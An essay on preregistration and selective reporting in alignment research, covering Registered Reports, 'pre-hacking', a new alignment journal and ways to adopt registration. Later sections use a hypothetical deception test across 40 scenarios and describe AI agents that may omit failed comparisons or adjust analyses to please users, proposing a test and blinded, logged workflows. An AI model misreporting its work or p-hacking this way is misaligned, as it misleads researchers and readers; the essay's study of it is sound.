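Suppose a journal publishes 80 percent of submissions with positive results and 20 percent of those with null results. Suppose also that a researcher with a null result who tries other analyses would find a significant one 60 percent of the time. Trying them would raise the researcher's chance of publication from 20 to 56 percent.

| Arrangement | Chance of publication with a positive result | Chance with a null result | Gain from a positive result |
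|---|---|---|---|
| No registration | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Private registration | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Registered Report, once accepted | 95% | 95% | None |

Private registration doesn't reduce the temptation to hide a failed prediction, because the researcher can publish a different analysis and never reveal the plan. Making the plan public adds a risk that someone will check it and notice the switch, but it doesn't make a null result more likely to be published.

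With a Registered Report, the journal has already committed to publishing, so a researcher who gets a null result doesn't need to search for a better one. Searching could backfire, because the reviewers will compare the paper with the plan. The missing 5 percent in the table allows for authors who abandon the plan or never finish.

A striking finding will still attract more citations, press coverage and job offers than a null one. Competition also moves to the first stage, where authors have to persuade reviewers that their question matters. Authors can still do trial runs in secret, although reviewers can make these less useful by asking for changes to the design, such as a second task.

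Machine learning researchers tried accepting papers before their authors had results at the NeurIPS workshops of 2020 and 2021. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe these workshops as small initiatives with few submissions compared with the main conferences. No one seems to have published how many of the hypotheses held up, so the workshops are not evidence that accepting papers early reduces false findings. They were also a weak test of the incentive, since a guaranteed workshop paper helps a career much less than a guaranteed main-conference paper.

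### Registering a design in order to disagree

Maziarz argues that even perfect plans, followed to the letter, would leave a literature full of contradictions. The argument has two premises:

- Researchers gain from publishing results that differ from earlier ones.
- Results depend on small changes in design and analysis.

If both are true, a researcher can read what others have found, register a design that will probably give a different answer, follow the plan honestly and publish the conflicting result. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking".

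For the first premise, Maziarz cites Goldfarb, who suggested in 1997 that journal editors favour significant results at first and later favour papers that overturn them. Pfeiffer and colleagues found that early replications in medicine contradicted the original result more often than expected by chance. For the second premise, Maziarz cites a count of nearly 7,000 ways to analyse a brain-imaging experiment. Holzmeister and colleagues pooled 19 research projects in the social sciences and found that the choice of design affected the estimates about as much as the choice of analysis.

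Contradictions could build up when teams register slightly different designs. If 20 teams run the same experiment and there is no effect, one of them should get a significant result by chance. If their designs differ instead, and the true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation equal to each study's standard error, about 17 percent of the studies will be significant. That is three to four of the 20, and some will point in opposite directions. Most of those teams will be right about the direction of the effect in their own design, but it would be a mistake to treat any one design's result as the answer to the general question.

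Contradictory results can also be informative. Maziarz mentions the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, which brought large benefits in trials that selected patients by a biomarker but no significant benefit in a later trial of other patients. The drug attacks the protein that the biomarker measures, so doctors learned from the difference whom to treat. The harm comes when authors choose a design for the answer it will give and readers don't notice that the answer depends on the design.

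#### Whether the premises hold in alignment

The second premise clearly applies to some toy-model research, as Mahale's conflicting circuit descriptions show. It applies less to theory. Two theorists can prove theorems that seem to conflict by starting from different assumptions, but they state those assumptions, so readers can compare them.

The first premise is harder to apply to alignment. Maziarz limits the argument to fields where many teams study the same question, such as psychology and epidemiology, and most alignment questions probably attract only a few teams. A researcher with no published result to contradict has the ordinary incentive to report a positive finding. Emergent misalignment is an exception, since several teams have reproduced the effect and argued about how broad it is. A researcher could now attract attention by registering a version of the experiment in which the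 effect disappears.

A single toy-model researcher can also do what Maziarz expects of a whole field. Psychologists have to guess which design will give a new answer, but someone training small networks can try 20 designs in a week. If the researcher registers each one privately and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A paper reporting only that result would contain a genuine registration and an honest analysis, but it wouldn't mention the other 19 designs.

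Maziarz's suggested remedies include multiverse analysis, which would expose this by requiring the researcher to report all 20 results.

### What authors gain and lose

Preregistration may slightly increase citations. In the matched comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, preregistered psychology papers averaged 18.3 citations, against 15.1 for the others. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). All the preregistered papers had also earned a badge or prize, and their samples were larger, so readers may have cited them for other reasons.

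Delay is a more obvious drawback. The Alignment Journal's plans, published in April 2026, give reviewers a nominal four weeks to submit a report. An author who wanted early acceptance would have to wait for at least one round of reports before training the first network. That wait would add little to the length of a clinical trial but a lot to a four-hour experiment. Registering without review takes only as long as writing the plan.

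Authors also worry that a rival will see their plan and publish first. The risk is greater for toy models than for most research, because the rival could finish the experiment in an afternoon. Keeping the plan private until publication prevents this but also lets the author hide failed predictions. Early acceptance offers some protection, since the journal has already agreed to publish. But the Alignment Journal lists manuscripts under review on its homepage, so it would have to decide whether to list proposals for experiments that nobody has run.

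Junior researchers could gain or lose more than others. A student on a three-month fellowship may not have time for two rounds of review. But a student whose only experiment gives a null result might have no paper without guaranteed publication. Both effects are plausible, but the studies of preregistration discussed here did not measure either one, or how often rivals copy registered plans.

### Where alignment research appears

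A rule works only if someone is in a position to apply it, and much alignment research never passes through a journal. The Alignment Journal's April plans describe a field scattered across venues with different weaknesses:

| Venue | Weaknesses, according to the journal | Who could require a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional journals | Slow, expensive and often unfamiliar with alignment | Editors |
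| Machine learning conferences | Rushed reviewers and too much emphasis on short-term capabilities | Programme chairs |
| Workshops | Weak quality filters and no formal publication | Organisers |
| Preprints, forum posts and laboratory reports | Uneven feedback, with expert review mostly for the most popular work | Nobody, unless a funder or employer does |

Early acceptance is hard to combine with a conference that has one deadline a year. The author would need one review before the experiment and another after it, and missing a deadline could delay the paper by a year. An approaching deadline may also encourage authors to settle for whichever analysis works, because they have no time to run a better experiment.

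Some venues are moving away from this model. On 29 October 2026, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) announced that it would accept papers throughout the year instead of reviewing them all for its annual conference. Its editors had found that assigning all the papers at once matched reviewers to papers by availability more than expertise, and that some papers needed longer discussion than the schedule allowed. They made the change to improve reviewing and did not mention preregistration, but a journal with rolling submissions could add two-stage review much more easily than a conference could.

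### Selective reporting by developers and safety researchers

Developers have commercial reasons to report tests their models pass. Safety researchers may have the opposite incentive, because an alarming failure attracts attention and can help justify more funding. In the discussion under the Alignment Journal's announcement, one participant recalled hearing complaints that developers publish their successes and that safety researchers pick the worst failures.

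Suppose researchers test a model for deception in 40 scenarios. It deceives people 0 percent of the time in 30 scenarios, 10 percent in eight, 40 percent in one and 80 percent in the last, an average of 5 percent. A developer could truthfully report 30 scenarios with no deception, while a safety researcher could truthfully report a scenario in which the model deceived people 80 percent of the time. Someone who read only one of these reports would misjudge how often the model deceives people.

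Selecting which results to report weakens some claims more than others. One reproducible failure proves that a model can deceive people, however many scenarios the researcher tried before finding it, but thirty selected successes cannot prove that the model is safe. Neither the selected failure nor the selected successes give a reliable estimate of how common deception is. "Emergent Misalignment", for example, reports a much higher rate of misaligned answers on its selected questions than on its preregistered ones.

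A registered list of scenarios would constrain both sides if it came with a promise to report every result, as Vaccaro's template requires for robustness checks. It would help less with a developer's internal tests, because the company decides which ones to publish and outsiders may never learn that the others took place.

### The Alignment Journal

The new *Alignment Journal* may be the most natural place to try early acceptance. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that it was open for submissions. Its homepage then listed four manuscripts under review and no published papers.

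Preregistration would have made little difference to those four papers. One extends a theorem about whether capable agents must contain a model of their surroundings. Another gives conditions under which optimising an imperfect measure of human values leads to catastrophe, and a third reviews methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The fourth, on panels of AI reviewers that approve or reject another agent's actions, is mostly mathematical but includes experiments with existing models.

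The scope and acceptance criteria that The Alignment Journal published in September do not include a rule on preregistration. Several of its other rules deal with the same problems:

- The editors want more negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason.
- Authors must give serious caveats due prominence, for example by putting them in the abstract.
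- Strict novelty is not always necessary, which slightly weakens the incentive that worries Maziarz.
- If authors have not shared the code or data that others need, the review summary should warn readers.

The rule on caveats could have changed the abstract of Li and Sreedhar's grammar paper, which omits the failed tests of their frequency theory. But the journal would reject much toy-model research without review, because it declines interpretability papers that report findings about a model without making a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

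Reporting on preregistration in the review summary would take little effort. For each accepted paper, a reviewer writes a short guide to its strengths and weaknesses, which appears alongside the authors' abstract. The reviewer could add a sentence on whether the authors registered their predictions and how many of those predictions failed. This would give authors credit for registering without requiring anyone to do so.

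The journal also creates a partial record of unpublished work by announcing manuscripts before it accepts them. In its April plans, it acknowledges that readers will be able to work out which papers it reviewed but never published. Readers still wouldn't see experiments that authors abandoned before submitting anything.

#### Required preregistration as a collective-action problem

In the discussion under the journal's announcement, managing editor Jess Riedel said early acceptance was probably a low priority given its cost. Riedel left the decision to the editorial board and asked to hear more if alignment research had a serious publication bias problem.

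Later in the same discussion, a participant argued that only compulsory preregistration could stop selective reporting, and that no journal could make it compulsory alone. If only one journal requires it, authors who dislike the rule will publish elsewhere, so that journal will lose papers and selective reporting will continue. If researchers agreed to ignore unregistered experiments, journals would have every reason to require preregistration, but the agreement would already have solved the problem.

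Medical editors overcame this problem in 2004, when the leading journals jointly announced a registration rule. Alignment editors would find it harder because, even if every journal and conference agreed, authors could still reach most of their intended readers by posting their results on a forum.

The argument is much weaker against an optional track for early acceptance. Such a track promises to publish null results, a promise authors cannot get elsewhere, so a single journal can offer it without driving anyone away. Another participant thought the format might be worthwhile for expensive computational experiments. Sceptics are also least able to rerun these experiments, and a reviewer who spots a design flaw beforehand can save the most money.

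### Five ways to adopt preregistration

| Form | Who bears the cost | Who checks compliance | Effect on the reward for positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary norm | Authors who choose to register | Readers who take an interest | None |
| Badge | The same authors, and the journal's staff | The journal's staff | None, though registering earns some credit |
| Early-acceptance track | Authors, who wait, and the journal, which reviews twice | Reviewers | Removes it at that journal |
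| Funder's condition | Grant holders and the funder's staff | The funder | None at journals, but the funder can treat null results equally |
| Mandate | All authors, including those with little to gain | Editors and reviewers | None |

A voluntary norm takes little effort to introduce, but the researchers who most need the constraint are the least likely to accept it. Badges have a similar weakness, and they can also mislead readers because badged psychology papers often contained undisclosed departures from their plans. A badge would be more informative if it certified that someone had compared the paper with its plan, but each comparison would take perhaps half a day.

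In an early-acceptance track, peer reviewers make that check. Under the Alignment Journal's tentative pay scale from April, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, before bonuses. Two reviewers would cost $1,000 for a 20-page paper, and having them review a ten-page proposal first would add $600. The journal estimates that a typical research paper in the United States costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce, so the extra review would add about 1 percent at most. Journals may have more trouble finding reviewers willing to review both the proposal and the paper than paying them.

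Vaccaro suggests that funders consider making preregistration a condition of grants for experiments on AI agents, as the US National Institutes of Health do for clinical trials. One advantage for alignment is that the condition would apply to researchers rather than venues, so it would cover forum posts and preprints that no editor sees. A funder could withhold the last payment until the grant holder had reported the outcome of every registered prediction, whether or not the work led to a paper. The condition would not reach developers who pay for their own research, and funders may themselves prefer grant holders who produce striking results.

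Mandates cover the most people, but their effect depends on enforcement. In economics and medicine, many researchers ignored registration rules and faced no penalty. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams favour a mandate for AI research but accept that publication venues and reviewers would have to agree to it. A general mandate would also have to exempt proofs, or theorists would file plans that commit them to nothing.

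Vaccaro proposes a weaker rule as a minimum for journals and conferences. Authors would state whether they had preregistered and, if not, why. Reviewers would ask how many configurations the authors had tested, and would expect unregistered studies to include thorough robustness checks and describe their findings as exploratory. This would take authors a few minutes, though it relies on their honesty.

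### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents are already reducing the work needed to run experiments and write plans. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (November 2026), Cotton-Barratt called empirical research the most obvious fit for current AI abilities and wrote that an agent can design and run an experiment on how two variables relate. Designing the metrics is often the hardest part, and Cotton-Barratt groups it with conceptual research, which requires different abilities.

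AI agents will let researchers try many more comparisons. Someone working alone might try a dozen in a week, while an agent could run hundreds overnight and draft a convincing explanation for the best one. If the agent's summary leaves out the failed comparisons, the researcher may never see them and could mislead readers without knowing it.

AI agents weaken the objection that preregistration takes too long. An agent could turn a researcher's notes into a detailed plan in minutes, list choices the researcher had overlooked, and test the analysis on simulated data. But a long plan would then be poor evidence of careful thought, because the author may not have read it. Reviewers already struggle to compare plans with papers, and they are unlikely to read an 80-page plan.

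Private registration is easier to abuse when agents can write plans quickly. In the number-list experiment, the networks might follow position, follow size or do neither. A researcher could have an agent write three detailed plans, each predicting a different outcome, register all three privately, and reveal only the one whose prediction came true. People could always do this, but writing three plans by hand would have taken days. A registry can prevent it by making all its entries public after a fixed period.

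AI could also make it easier to check papers against their registered plans. The Alignment Journal intends to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, and is considering giving reviewers reports from Refine, a service that takes about 30 minutes and costs $30 to $50 per paper. A similar tool could compare a registered plan with the paper and code, then list the differences for a person to judge. That would remove much of the labor that has made registration rules hard to enforce. Authors could also run it before submitting to catch deviations they forgot to disclose.

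Vaccaro's study does not address whether agents themselves p-hack, because it treats agents as the subjects of experiments, not as the researchers. An easy test would be to give an agent 1,000 datasets that contain no effect and, for half of them, mention which result the user hopes to see. An unbiased agent would report a significant effect about 5 percent of the time in both halves. A higher rate in the half with the hint would mean that the agent was adjusting its analysis to please the user.

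Researchers who use agents can reduce this risk by not telling them the hypothesis. One agent could run the sweep, and another could do a blinded analysis. A log that the agents cannot edit would record every run, including any they leave out of their summaries. The researcher would still have to decide whether the registered metric measures what the claim is about. An agent that follows a badly chosen metric will produce a misleading result faster than a person would.
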